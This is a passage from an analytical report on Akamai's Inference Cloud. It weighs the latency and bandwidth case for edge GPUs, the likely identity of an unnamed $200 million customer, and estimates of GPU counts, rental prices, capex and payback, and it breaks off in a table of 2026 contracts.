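An overloaded GPU is a much bigger problem than a distant one. The network trip delays only the start of an answer, because the remaining tokens follow in a steady stream. At 24 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about 21 seconds, and the 37 ms delay is less than 0.2% of that. ABI Research concludes that moving many language models closer to users may bring only marginal improvements.

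Voice assistants are more sensitive to delay. According to NVIDIA, a conversation feels slow if the response takes more than about 500 ms. Within that time, the system has to detect that the user has stopped speaking, convert the sound into tokens, wait for a free GPU and produce the beginning of an answer. A 40 ms trip uses 8% of that time, which is a disadvantage but hardly a prohibitive one.

Some games need a server close to the player. Akamai says that studios are using its service for computer-controlled characters that react in under 50 ms. If the network trip took 40 ms, the model would have only 10 ms to respond. Even on a nearby server, a 49-billion-parameter model that needs 90 ms to produce its first token would be too slow, so these studios must be using much smaller models or something other than a language model.

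McGowan said on the February call that some customers found even a data center in another US state too far away and wanted GPUs within a "couple of hundred miles". Two hundred miles is about 320 km, or a 3.2 ms round trip. Customers who care about the difference between 3 ms and 10 ms are probably running something other than a large chatbot.

*From Factories to the Fabric* (McCarthy, 2026), a note by the market research firm IDC hosted on Akamai's website, puts the round trip to a centralized cloud at more than 100 ms. If travel through fiber caused all of that delay, the data center would be 10,000 km away, farther than Los Angeles is from London. Delays that long also happen over shorter distances, but part of the cause is often the user's Wi-Fi or mobile connection, which an edge data center cannot fix. A few large data centers on each continent would remove most of the remaining delay.

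Delays can add up when an AI agent calls a model many times in a row, as Akamai pointed out when it launched Inference Cloud. Twenty calls over 4,000 km instead of 300 km would add 740 ms. But if the agent's software runs in the same data center as the model, those calls stay inside the building. The delay then comes mainly from the user's first request and from any outside websites or databases the agent uses.

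Edge servers can reduce delay even if all the GPUs are in one place. Opening a new secure connection usually takes two round trips before the request can go out, so the network delay over 4,000 km totals about 120 ms. If an edge server 300 km from the user handles those two round trips and forwards the request over a connection that is already open, the total falls to about 46 ms. CDNs have long done this for websites. The customer already buys content delivery from Akamai and may well combine it with the cluster, though Akamai has not said so.

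### A test that favors the edge

NVIDIA has published one result that seems to contradict the case for central clusters. The cable company Comcast ran a small voice model on RTX PRO 6000 cards. It compared four cards in one central cluster with four cards spread over four sites, under normal traffic and a sudden burst of conversations.

The distributed cards stayed within the 500 ms limit. In the burst, they produced 42,362 tokens per second, 80.9% more than under normal traffic, while the central cluster's output fell. NVIDIA reports the cost per token was 52.8% lower at the distributed sites in normal traffic and 76.1% lower in the burst.

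Its explanation is that a distant cluster loses part of the 500 ms to travel and has to keep its GPUs less busy so that no request waits too long. This makes sense, but a 40 ms trip still leaves 460 ms, so distance alone hardly seems enough to make each token more than four times as expensive. Four cards in one place should also handle a burst of requests at least as well as four separate ones, because any free card can take the next request.

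The comparison also provides little evidence about clusters with thousands of cards, and NVIDIA wants to sell GPUs to telecoms companies. 6GWorld's *AI Grid, Unpacked* does not treat the early examples from NVIDIA's partners as proof that the whole model works at industry scale.

### Where the data has to stay

Some customers need GPUs in a particular country because of privacy laws or industry rules. Akamai advertises "localized fine-tuning" for them, which adapts a model without moving the training data to another region.

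This is a good reason to have GPUs in many countries, regardless of latency. But it requires only one site per country, or perhaps one for the whole European Union, rather than thousands. It also does not justify choosing a single cluster unless all of the customer's data can stay in the cluster's country.

### The Scotiabank analyst's objection

On the February call, Scotiabank analyst Patrick Colville said edge computing on ordinary processors was "a good market, but it wasn't enormous", because most computing took place either on people's own devices or in the central data centers of the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). He asked why edge computing on GPUs would be any different.

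Earlier edge ventures support his view. According to ABI Research, MobileEdgeX, Ericsson's Edge Gravity and Cox Edge failed because demand was limited and it was unclear how to make money. Akamai's own figures are also consistent with his view. CIS brought in only 7% of the company's revenue in 2025, and that includes ordinary Linode servers in large data centers.

Leighton replied that GPUs had become fast enough for distance to matter. When a model took seconds to respond, nobody noticed the network delay, but a spoken conversation with an AI character now needs responses within a few tens of milliseconds. He is right in principle. If a model needs only 20 ms to respond, the total wait is 23 ms from 300 km away and 60 ms from 4,000 km away. The argument will get stronger as models get faster, although many people will hardly notice the difference in a chat window.

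He emphasized bandwidth even more. He said a central data center does not have the capacity to generate or process "millions of personalized videos concurrently". Video is much bigger than text. NVIDIA gives a rate of about 5.5 megabits per second for Lucy 2, a video model from the company Decart, and calculates that ten minutes of it contain 825,000 times as much data as a session with a text model. That multiplier is too high for most purposes, because it implies a text session of only about 500 bytes, or fewer than 100 words. If the session had 5,000 words, the video would still be about 14,000 times as big.

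A million such videos at once would need 5.5 terabits per second, but a data center would probably run out of GPUs long before bandwidth. Even if each card could generate ten videos at once, 4,000 cards would send out only 220 gigabits per second, about half the capacity of a single 400-gigabit connection. Generating video near the viewer can still save money on long-distance data transfer, but bandwidth limits don't require a cluster of this size to be at the edge.

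Leighton's argument works better for video from cameras, because one GPU can often analyze many feeds. NVIDIA estimates that 1,000 high-resolution cameras put a constant load of tens of gigabits per second on the main network if a central site processes everything. Processing the video nearby can cut this to a few gigabits per second, because the edge site passes on mainly alerts and short descriptions.

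Video analysis is also the first use of AT&T's grid. AT&T runs it from six regional data centers and has ruled out GPUs at cell sites for now, according to ABI Research. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA Vision for the Future of Telcos* describes AI at thousands of cell sites as hard to justify. GPUs in 20 cities therefore look much more realistic for Akamai than GPUs at all 4,400 of its edge sites.

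There is some other evidence of demand at the edge. Leighton said all three big US hyperscalers use Akamai's computing services, even though they have their own clouds, because Akamai can run their software in more places. He did not say how much they spend.

The $200 million contract adds little to this evidence. McCarthy calls it proof that the appetite for edge-based inference is "both real and highly lucrative", but the GPUs are all in one data center, and Akamai has not said that they need to be near anyone. When an analyst asked why the customer had chosen Akamai, Leighton named performance, cost and trust. He had earlier linked performance to Akamai's many locations but did not mention location in that answer.

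The contract shows that a large technology company will rent GPUs from Akamai, which is good for Akamai whether or not Colville is right. But it does not prove Colville right, because one customer's needs are weak evidence about a whole market and part of the money goes to services on the distributed cloud. The same caution applies to later contracts, such as the one for robotics development, worth more than $600 million, that Akamai (2026) announced in August.

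Steady sales by the hour or token in all 20 cities would be much better evidence for Leighton's view. Growth in CIS revenue cannot show whether he is right, because that category combines big clusters, ordinary cloud servers and programs at the edge.

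## Who is the customer, and why would it rent from Akamai?

Akamai has not named the customer, and no established news outlet seems to have identified it. Fierce Network left it unnamed in March. In May, The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years* still called it "unnamed", while naming Anthropic as the buyer in another Akamai contract. Akamai's disclosures rule out several companies but do not identify the customer.

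The customer probably rents because GPUs and data center space are scarce and this cluster is too small to justify building a data center.

### What Akamai has said

Most of the useful information comes from Akamai's February call, where an analyst asked whether the buyer was new. McGowan said it was already using Akamai for content delivery and security but "wasn't one of our largest customers". The two companies had been talking for several months about what he called "a pretty exciting workload".

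Akamai and the customer also signed the contract outside the customer's normal renewal cycle. At a renewal, a supplier can cut the price of one product in return for a bigger order of another, which makes the new order look better than it is. McGowan said that Akamai was not "horsetrading" delivery for computing and that the new spending was "100% additive". The spending is additional for Akamai, but the customer may have moved some of the work from another cloud.

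Akamai's other descriptions of the customer are vaguer. Leighton called it "such a pivotal player in the AI ecosystem", and on 16 March Akamai counted it among "major technology providers". Either phrase could describe a developer of AI models, a chip company or a large software company. Akamai also benefits from making its customers sound important. The facts McGowan gave are more reliable, since executives can face legal trouble for misleading investors on an earnings call.

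The Next Web wrote that Akamai did not have this customer two years earlier. Akamai has not said so, and McGowan did not mention how long the customer had been buying delivery and security.

### Which companies can be ruled out?

On Akamai's *AKAM Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 7 May, an analyst asked whether the closure of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would hurt Akamai. Leighton replied that OpenAI "is not and has not been a customer", which rules it out as the February buyer. Akamai's statements also separate the buyer from several other companies, with varying degrees of certainty:

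| Company | Why it is probably a different one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It had never been an Akamai customer as of May 2026 | Follows from Akamai's statements |
| The robotics developer announced in August 2026 | Akamai called it a new customer | Follows from Akamai's statements |
| The frontier model company announced in May 2026 | Leighton spoke of two companies | Strongly implied by Akamai |
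| The customer of the $100 million contract of 2025 | It already used a lot of Akamai's cloud | Inferred |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | All three already used Akamai's computing services | Inferred |

The robotics developer is a different company from the February buyer. In its August results, Akamai described the developer as "also a new customer", whereas the February buyer was an existing one. Even if "new" meant only new to cloud services, it would not describe the February buyer, which had signed its own cloud contract six months earlier.

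A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In May, Leighton said the frontier model company's contract came "on the heels of" the February deal with a company "also at the forefront of the AI revolution", and then called both buyers "these leaders in AI". Akamai did not name the new buyer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic signs $1.8bn cloud contract with Akamai*, Bloomberg's source was a person with direct knowledge of the matter.

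Akamai publicly named Anthropic in September, when the two companies signed a much larger contract. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, described this contract as an extension of a deal from earlier in the year, which supports Bloomberg's report. Kelly did not say which deal, so in theory it could have been the February one, but Leighton's phrase "these leaders" makes that unlikely. Kelly also linked the earlier deal to $2.8 billion, but that is the total Akamai had signed with all its cloud customers by August.

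### The $100 million contract of 2025

Akamai announced this contract in February 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported that the buyer, again unnamed, was "one of the world's largest technology companies". Akamai agreed to run managed Kubernetes clusters for it, spread user traffic across them and provide security. Kubernetes is software that starts, stops and moves programs across many servers. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of servers managed together, and it does not need GPUs.

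Leighton said at the time that the customer was already using "substantial cloud infrastructure services for a variety of media applications". It had special needs in Scandinavia, and Akamai was building out a data center there to serve it throughout Europe. McGowan expected construction of this kind to cost about 1% of Akamai's 2025 revenue, or roughly $40 million. The contract began producing revenue in the fourth quarter of that year.

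Akamai has never said outright that the two customers are different companies. The best evidence that they are is McGowan's answer in February 2026, when the analyst asked whether the $200 million buyer had been a cloud customer or had used another part of Akamai's business. McGowan mentioned only delivery and security, which does not fit a substantial cloud customer. He also discussed both contracts in a later answer without connecting them. This is fairly good evidence, but a short spoken answer can easily leave something out.

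McGowan's remark in the transcript, "It's not the same customer," does not establish that the $100 million and $200 million contracts have different buyers. He was answering an analyst who had asked whether the $100 million customer was the same as a social networking platform that had recently moved more of its work to Akamai.

The three hyperscalers are unlikely buyers for the same reason as the $100 million customer. Leighton also said that two of them are large delivery and security customers, which seems inconsistent with a buyer that was not among the largest customers.

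### What will the customer run?

A few remarks support the view that the customer will mainly use the compute for inference. Leighton called the work "this critical an application", and in Akamai's March release Karon mentioned the performance that the customer's "end-users expect". Both remarks suggest a service for many people rather than research. An analyst also congratulated Akamai on the "large AI inferencing deal", and Leighton did not correct him, though that is weak evidence.

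Akamai has not said what the service is. In February, Leighton listed uses including translation, image and video generation, customer support bots, games and robotics, but he was describing the interests of all potential customers. The GPUs suit most of these uses, so the hardware does not narrow the list much.

### Why rent?

A large technology company that needs several thousand GPUs can build its own data center, put its own servers in a colocation site, or rent them from a cloud company.

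Building a data center makes little sense for a cluster this small. If it has 2,000 to 9,000 GPUs, the cards alone draw 1.2 to 5.4 megawatts. McGowan said in May that Akamai's large computing sites typically have 5 to 10 megawatts. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with over 220,000 GPUs, has more than 300 megawatts, according to The Next Web. A new data center also often takes two years or more to plan and build, while Akamai expected to start earning revenue from this cluster less than a year after signing.

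Colocation is the more serious alternative, because Akamai uses it itself. Akamai buys the servers and puts them in other companies' data centers. The customer could do the same and avoid paying Akamai's profit margin, so it must see some advantage in having Akamai do the work.

Scarcity is one likely reason. In February, McGowan described the GPU supply chain as "pretty tight" and the colocation market as "tight". Memory chips had become so expensive that Akamai added about $200 million to its planned 2026 capital expenditure. In May, he said many customers wanted dedicated capacity "because there is scarcity in the marketplace", and that potential customers wanted far more GPUs than Akamai had or expected to get. Akamai rents a lot of colocation space from many suppliers, so it may find a suitable site faster than a company that rents less, though a major technology company presumably has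 good suppliers too.

A customer that rents leaves the shortage for its supplier to deal with, but it may still have to wait. McGowan said in May that Akamai was "not concerned about access to power or colo". Six months later, supply chain and data center delays had pushed some of Akamai's revenue out of the fourth quarter, Lincoln (2026) reported in *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

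Renting also means the customer does not have to pay for all the hardware upfront or hire people to run it. The customer can leave at the end of the four years, and Akamai then has to find a use for the old chips. But the four-year minimum gives the customer less flexibility.

A company short of computing power may sign with Akamai even when it has other large suppliers, as Anthropic did. According to The Next Web, Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, has taken all the capacity of Colossus 1 and is considering designing its own chips. Such a company does whatever adds capacity soon, whether that is renting or building. The February customer may be in a similar position, but Akamai has said nothing that confirms it.

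### Akamai's own explanation

Leighton said the customer chose Akamai for performance, cost and trust. This is the seller's account, and the customer has not given its own reasons.

Performance is hard to judge without knowing the service. Other cloud companies rent out the same card, so the card alone does not explain why the customer chose Akamai.

Cost may well have mattered. McGowan said Akamai gives volume discounts for large, long contracts. Leighton cited an Indian chatbot company that paid 45% less than it would have paid a hyperscaler, and on the August call Akamai (2026) added a patent analysis company in Singapore that cut its infrastructure costs by 20%. But Akamai picked these examples, and both customers are probably much smaller than this one. A major technology company can also negotiate large discounts with a hyperscaler.

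Trust is a plausible reason for the customer to rent from Akamai, since it already relied on the company for security and delivery. Leighton said of that trust, "I think that makes a big difference." The customer knew how Akamai handled problems, and its lawyers and security staff had presumably approved Akamai as a supplier, which can save a lot of time in a big purchase.

Akamai's many locations may be another reason, but mainly for the other cloud services in the contract.

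Leighton said in May that "every deal is competitive" and named the hyperscalers and "neo-clouds" as the main competitors. Neo-clouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out GPUs. Akamai has not said which competitors it beat for this contract or whether the customer also rents from them.

### Why can Akamai keep the name secret?

McGowan's statement that Akamai was "not at liberty" to name the buyer suggests that the contract has a confidentiality clause. Such clauses are common. Naming the buyer could give competitors a hint about a future product and show other suppliers how urgently it needs GPUs. Akamai does name customers when they agree. In August, it announced that the security company CrowdStrike had switched to Akamai for web security and content delivery.

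US securities rules do not generally require a company to publish its customer contracts. A listed company has to report a "material definitive agreement" to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), normally within four business days, if it signs one outside the ordinary course of business. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would consider the agreement important. Selling cloud services is Akamai's ordinary business, so even a large sale does not usually fall under this rule.

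There is an exception for contracts on which the company's business substantially depends, such as an agreement to sell most of what it produces. The company has to report such a contract and file a copy, but can black out immaterial details that it treats as confidential.

Accounting rules also require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. It must state the amount, but it doesn't have to name the customer. The SEC used to require the name of such a customer if losing it would seriously harm the company. Since 2020, the SEC has instead asked companies to describe any material dependence on certain customers.

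The $200 million contract is far below these levels. It averages $50 million a year, while ten percent of Akamai's 2025 revenue is about $421 million. The customer would have to spend another $371 million a year on delivery and security to reach the threshold, which is implausible for a company that was not among Akamai's largest customers. Akamai therefore probably announced the contract because it was good news for investors, not because it had to, though anything it chose to announce still had to be accurate.

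The September contract with Anthropic is much larger, averaging about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's 2025 revenue. Kelly reports that Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy stock at a set price. A deal on these terms is hardly a routine sale, which may help explain why Akamai named Anthropic in September but not in May. Anthropic may also have agreed to the announcement.

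If the February customer is a listed company, the same rules apply to it, and $50 million a year is a small purchase for a major technology company. It would have little reason to mention Akamai in its filings. The customer's name is more likely to come out through a leak, as Anthropic's did in May, or because it decides to talk about its new service.

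## What does $200 million buy, and does Akamai earn back its outlay?

At Akamai's list price, $200 million pays for about 2,280 GPUs running continuously for four years. Some of the money goes to other services, which lowers that number, and large customers get a discount, which raises it, so the real number is probably between 2,000 and 3,000. Akamai should earn back the cost of the hardware in about two years if the discount is moderate and about three if it is large. Most of the upfront costs fall in 2026, but hardly any of the revenue does.

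### The price of a GPU-hour

Cloud companies usually rent out GPUs by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Akamai's price list has the RTX PRO 6000 at $2.50 an hour. McGowan mentioned the card's list price on Akamai's February call and must have said "two-fifty", but the transcript has "$250 million". The price includes 16 virtual processors, 176 GB of ordinary memory and 1 TB of storage, but not outgoing data. Two cards cost $5 an hour and four cost $10, so there is no published discount for quantity.

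Akamai began renting out the card on 27 February 2026, according to its *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPU (limited availability)* (2026). A monthly price cap on GPUs made continuous use a little cheaper at first. CostBench's *Akamai pricing verification* (2026) recorded a price of $1,665 a month in June, or about $2.28 an hour for a card that runs all month. Akamai dropped the cap on 1 July, according to its *New billing model for G8 Linodes, GPU Linodes, and additional IPv4* (2026), so a full month at $2.50 an hour now costs about $1,825. It also introduced higher rates for this card in Europe, Singapore and Jakarta.

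Akamai's price is fairly low for the market. Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)*, compared what nine other companies charge customers who make no long commitment:

| Provider | Lowest US price per GPU-hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vast.ai | $1.72 (median of ten hosts in the US and Canada) |
| Nebius | $1.80 |
| Runpod | $2.49 |
| CoreWeave | $2.50 |
| Modal | $3.03 |
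| Amazon | $3.36 |
| Google | $4.50 |
| Oracle | $4.50 |
| Microsoft | $5.50 |

Akamai's list price is the same as CoreWeave's and about 17% below the median of $3.03. The hyperscalers charge much more, but the machines differ. Microsoft's comes with 144 virtual processors per GPU, nine times as many as Akamai's.

Some companies charged less than $2 per GPU-hour in early 2026. Latitude.sh's *New GPU instance* advertised reserved servers with the same edition of the card from $1.97. Hydra Host's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell* listed the workstation edition in Britain at $1.20, or $0.80 for customers who accept interruptions. Akamai discounts large, long contracts, so a customer that reserves thousands of cards for four years is unlikely to pay the full $2.50. A price between $1.50 and $2.50 seems reasonable.

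### How many GPUs does the money pay for?

Four years have 35,040 hours. If the customer spent everything on GPUs at the list price, it would get

$200 million ÷ (35,040 hours × $2.50) ≈ 2,280 GPUs.

But the contract also covers other cloud services. McGowan said only that a "large majority" of the money was for Inference Cloud. The 80% and 90% columns below are assumptions about what he meant.

| Price per GPU-hour | 100% for GPUs | 90% for GPUs | 80% for GPUs |
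|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 2,280 | 2,050 | 1,830 |
| $2.00 | 2,850 | 2,570 | 2,280 |
| $1.50 | 3,810 | 3,420 | 3,040 |

Akamai called the cluster "multi-thousand", which should mean at least 2,000 GPUs. The 1,830 in the top right corner is too low, so the customer either gets a discount or spends more than 80% on GPUs.

Prices also rule out the very large GPU counts that "multi-thousand" would allow. If 80% of the money paid for 9,000 GPUs, Akamai would receive $0.51 per GPU-hour, well below even Hydra Host's price for interruptible work. It would receive $0.91 with 5,000 GPUs and $1.14 with 4,000. A contract for much more than 3,500 GPUs looks like a bad deal for Akamai.

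The number of GPUs could be higher for two reasons. The $200 million is a minimum, and Akamai may have built a larger cluster because it expects the customer to use more. Akamai also hasn't said when the four years begin. If they began at signing, the customer would have the GPUs for only about three years and four months, and the same money would pay for about 20% more of them.

### What does Akamai have to spend?

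In February, McGowan announced two large additions to Akamai's 2026 capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on lasting assets such as servers. About $250 million was to expand Inference Cloud, and about $200 million was to cover higher server prices.

Only part of the combined $450 million is for this customer, so the total isn't comparable to the $200 million contract. The $250 million pays for GPUs in many cities, and this customer takes only some of them. Leighton called its share a "substantial portion", and McGowan called it "a good chunk". The other $200 million covers higher prices for servers throughout the company, including many that have nothing to do with this customer.

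The rest of the $250 million is riskier, because in February Akamai hadn't announced a buyer for it. An analyst from William Blair asked whether Akamai was comfortable building more than its customers had ordered. Leighton didn't answer directly. McGowan had earlier described the purchase as "very well informed". The rush of trial customers for the first GPUs is encouraging, but trial customers haven't committed to four years of payments.

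### Why did servers get more expensive?

McGowan blamed the price of memory chips, which had risen dramatically because of the AI boom. Every server needs memory to hold the data it is working on, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the world's supply. AI data centers buy enormous amounts, including the high-bandwidth memory for chips like the B200. High-bandwidth memory takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other kinds, and new factories take years to build.

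GPU servers contain a lot of memory. Latitude.sh's machine with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards has 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, plus 768 GB on the cards. According to Peterson, NVIDIA's price for one card rose from $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in November 2026, mainly because of the memory shortage.

Servers without GPUs have also become more expensive. *Hetzner's price increases reached 209%* (Webhosting.today, 2026) reports that the German hosting company Hetzner raised the monthly price of one such plan from $46.49 to $141.49 in June.

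Rental prices for the RTX PRO 6000 have risen much more slowly than the price of the card. Peterson's average for the nine providers rose 2.4%, from $3.19 in early August to $3.27 in November. Companies that bought their cards early can tolerate this, but anyone who buys now must pay nearly twice the launch price and compete with them. Akamai was already ordering the chips for this contract in February. If it agreed on prices then, it probably avoided some of the later increase in card prices.

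### Does $1 of capex bring in $1 of revenue?

Akamai's rule of thumb for its cloud business is that $1 of capex brings in about $1 of revenue. On the February call, Sanjit Singh of Morgan Stanley referred to discussions of the rule in earlier quarters and asked whether it still held. McGowan said it would not quite hold for this purchase, because of memory prices, but was "not that far off".

Neither of them said whether the dollar of revenue comes every year or only once. It almost certainly comes every year, because if Akamai received only $1 in total for each $1 it spent on servers, it would lose money on them after paying for space, electricity and staff.

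McGowan's comment on hourly rentals supports this reading. He said that renting at the list price would bring in a little more than the rule suggests. A card that is busy all year earns

8,760 hours × $2.50 = $21,900.

If this is slightly more than the capex, Akamai pays about $20,000 for each GPU, including its share of the server and other equipment. That is plausible for a card that cost $8,565 at launch. If the rule meant revenue over four years, the capex would be almost $88,000 per GPU, which is far too high.

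Under the rule, revenue may arrive in a later year than the spending. Akamai planned to spend 10% to 13% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly $440 million to $590 million, on computing equipment. It forecast that CIS revenue would grow by about $150 million that year, only a quarter to a third of that spending. Some of the gap comes from timing, and some of the money goes to higher memory prices or to replacing old servers, which adds no revenue.

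### How long until the hardware pays for itself?

Akamai has not published the costs of this contract, but a simple estimate is possible. All the figures in this table are assumptions:

| Per GPU | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price | $2.00 an hour | 20% below Akamai's list price |
| Hardware | $25,000 | About $12,000 for the card and $13,000 for its share of the server, network and storage |
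| Colocation | $2,400 a year | 1 kilowatt of capacity at $200 a month |
| Electricity | $1,140 a year | 1 kilowatt plus 30% for cooling, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff, repairs and software | $1,500 a year | A rough guess |
| Useful life | 4 years | The length of the contract |

This estimate counts electricity separately from colocation because many colocation contracts bill it separately. The card uses up to 600 watts, and the rest of the kilowatt is for its share of the processors, fans, network and storage. The $12,000 card price is about halfway between NVIDIA's launch price and the November price. A large buyer like Akamai may well pay less.

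Each GPU then earns $17,520 a year and costs $5,040 a year to run. The difference is $12,480, so the hardware pays for itself in

$25,000 ÷ $12,480 per year ≈ 2.0 years.

Peterson calculates that buying a card instead of renting one pays off after 7 to 13 months. But the calculation leaves out the server, electricity and maintenance, and the card is only about half of the hardware cost here.

The next table applies the estimate to the whole contract, again assuming that 80% of the money, or $40 million a year, is for GPUs. At a lower price, Akamai has to supply more GPUs for the same revenue.

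| | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,040 | 2,280 | 1,830 |
| Hardware cost | $76 million | $57 million | $46 million |
| Running costs per year | $15 million | $12 million | $9 million |
| Payback time | 3.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Surplus after four years | $23 million | $57 million | $77 million |
| Yearly revenue per $1 of hardware | $0.53 | $0.70 | $0.88 |

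The last row compares the contract with the rule of thumb. The contract falls short of $1 in all three cases, though only slightly at the list price, which fits McGowan's answer that the rule would not quite hold. The hardware cost would be 18% to 30% of the $250 million investment, which also fits "a substantial portion". If the customer's share were half, Akamai would spend $125 million on hardware to earn $40 million a year, and the payback would take more than four years with the same running costs as in the $2.00 case.

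The surplus overstates profit because it leaves out the cost of sales staff, management and taxes. It is 36% of the GPU revenue at $2.00 an hour and 14% at $1.50. According to VectorShift's (2026) machine-written summary of Akamai's May call, some large CIS deals may have operating margins below 30%. That is about what this estimate would give after subtracting the missing costs.

Akamai also gives up the return it could earn on money it spends on hardware. In 2025, it borrowed $1.725 billion at 0.25% interest and was earning about 4% on the part it had invested in securities, according to the *AKAM Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Giving up 4% on $25,000 costs $1,000 a year, which would lengthen the payback by about two months.

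### Which assumption matters most?

The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. In the original estimate, payback takes 2.0 years and the surplus is about $24,900 per GPU.

| Assumption | Bad case | Good case | Payback in years | Surplus per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price per hour | $1.50 | $2.50 | 3.1 to 1.5 | $7,400 to $42,400 |
| Years of paid use | 3 | 6 | 2.0 in both cases | $12,400 to $32,400 |
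| Hardware cost | $32,000 | $20,000 | 2.6 to 1.6 | $17,900 to $29,900 |
| Colocation per kilowatt and month | $300 | $150 | 2.2 to 1.9 | $20,100 to $27,300 |
| Electricity per kilowatt-hour | $0.15 | $0.06 | 2.1 to 1.9 | $22,600 to $26,700 |

The rental price matters most by far, and it is the number Akamai is least likely to publish. With the other assumptions unchanged, Akamai breaks even over four years at about $1.29 an hour. If the hardware costs $32,000 per GPU, the break-even price rises to $1.49.

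The second factor is how many years of paid use Akamai gets from the hardware. This doesn't change the payback time, but it determines how much Akamai earns afterward. In the bad case, the customer leaves after three years and owes nothing more. If it left after two, Akamai would have recovered the cost of the hardware and earned nothing beyond that, so the undisclosed exit terms matter a lot. In the good case, Akamai rents out the cards for two more years at $1.00 an hour. This is uncertain because the cards will be more than five years old by the end of 2030, and much faster ones will be available.

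Hardware costs Akamai more than colocation and electricity combined. Despite the attention AI's power use gets, electricity costs Akamai only about a tenth of the rent it receives, even at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

A discount for a guaranteed contract can be a good trade for Akamai. A card that rents for $2.50 an hour but is rented 60% of the time brings in the same revenue as one reserved full-time at $1.50 an hour. Akamai had only just begun renting out these cards by the hour, so it didn't yet know how much of the time they would be rented. McGowan admitted this on the February call and said Akamai had planned for a range of outcomes.

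### Why do the costs come first?

Akamai has to pay for the GPUs, and perhaps rent for the data center space, months before the customer finishes its tests and full revenue begins.

Akamai also faced costs before revenue with the large cloud contracts it signed in early 2025. On the August 2025 call, McGowan said new computing capacity would raise colocation and related costs by about 1% of revenue, or roughly $10 million a quarter, starting in the third quarter. He expected the contracts to bring in revenue only from late that year. One customer had planned to move an application to Akamai's cloud, but Akamai first had to build capacity in a place where it had not intended to expand.

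The supplier doesn't fully control the schedule, either. McGowan said customers may refuse to move an application during a busy season, and there was "no guarantee" they would move when planned. If 2,280 GPUs sit idle for three months, the supplier incurs about $1.4 million in colocation fees and $3.6 million in depreciation under the assumptions above, and $10 million of revenue arrives later than planned.

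Companies use depreciation to spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Akamai buys a $25,000 GPU and expects to use it for four years, it subtracts $6,250 from its profit each year, but it pays the full $25,000 much sooner. Heavy investment therefore reduces a company's cash immediately and its profits for years.

The operating lease obligations on Akamai's balance sheet had already risen from $1.09 billion to $1.57 billion during 2025, according to its annual results. These leases cover offices and other property as well as data center space, but cloud expansion is probably the main reason for the increase.

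### The February forecast and the share price

Akamai published its forecast for 2026 on the same day as the contract:

| | 2025 result | 2026 forecast in February |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.208 billion | $4.40 billion to $4.55 billion |
| Operating margin | 30% | 26% to 28% |
| Earnings per share | $7.12 | $6.20 to $7.20 |
| Capex as a share of revenue | about 19% | 23% to 26% |

The operating margin is the percentage of revenue left after the costs of running the business. Akamai's version leaves out some costs, mainly the shares it gives to employees. With those costs included, the 2025 margin was 13%. The 2025 capex figure comes from Akamai's cash flow statement, so it may differ slightly from the measure in the forecast.

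McGowan attributed the lower margin mainly to colocation and depreciation for the growing cloud business. Akamai had recently cut jobs, but it planned to spend the savings on sales and cloud infrastructure. Its forecast implied higher revenue but probably lower operating profit, at $1.14 billion to $1.27 billion compared with $1.25 billion in 2025.

The capex forecast works out to between $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion. McGowan said it would have been 18% to 22% of revenue without the higher hardware prices, and that if one also set aside the Inference Cloud purchase, the rest was at the lower end of Akamai's usual range. He was right, and even slightly understated the point, since the rest would be around 13% to 16% of revenue, while in August 2025 Akamai had expected to spend about 20% that year. But investors had good reason to include the purchase, because Akamai wanted to make more like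 it.

The share price fell sharply the next day, 20 February. Briefing.com's *Akamai Tech Powers Down Despite Q4 Beat* (2026) attributed the fall to an earnings forecast well below analysts' expectations for both the first quarter and the full year. Results for the fourth quarter of 2025 had beaten expectations, and the revenue forecast was in line with them. Briefing.com attributed the weak earnings forecast mainly to investment in Inference Cloud and the cost of memory. It still thought the spending supported Akamai's longer-term growth and counted the $200 million contract among the good news.

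Analysts had focused on the same problem during the call. Singh asked about the rule of thumb, and Mike Cikos of Needham asked whether Akamai was changing how it bought servers now that they cost so much more. McGowan said Akamai was looking at other suppliers but would change little else.

The fall in the share price is therefore weak evidence of whether this contract is a good one. The contract is also too small to affect Akamai's profits much. Even the $57 million surplus in the middle case is only about $14 million a year, or 1% of Akamai's 2025 operating profit. Investors were reacting to a larger change. Akamai's spending had been fairly steady, and the company was starting to buy expensive hardware ahead of its revenue. In May, Akamai raised its capex forecast again, to 40–42% of revenue (MarketBeat, 2026).

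## What has Akamai signed since, how is it paying, and has the revenue arrived?

Akamai has signed three much larger cloud contracts since February, worth about $14 billion in total. It is paying for the equipment with cash from its existing business and $3.5 billion it borrowed in May. The revenue is arriving later than planned, and Akamai will almost certainly miss its target of at least 50% growth in CIS revenue for 2026. The $200 million contract has probably begun to produce revenue, although the evidence is indirect.

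### The contracts of 2026

| Announced | Total | Length | Average per year | Customer | Computing | Linked capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $200 million | 4 years | $50 million | Unnamed US technology company | GPUs | Part of a $250 million investment |
| May | $1.8 billion | 7 years | $257 million | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | Not disclosed | $800 million to $825 million |
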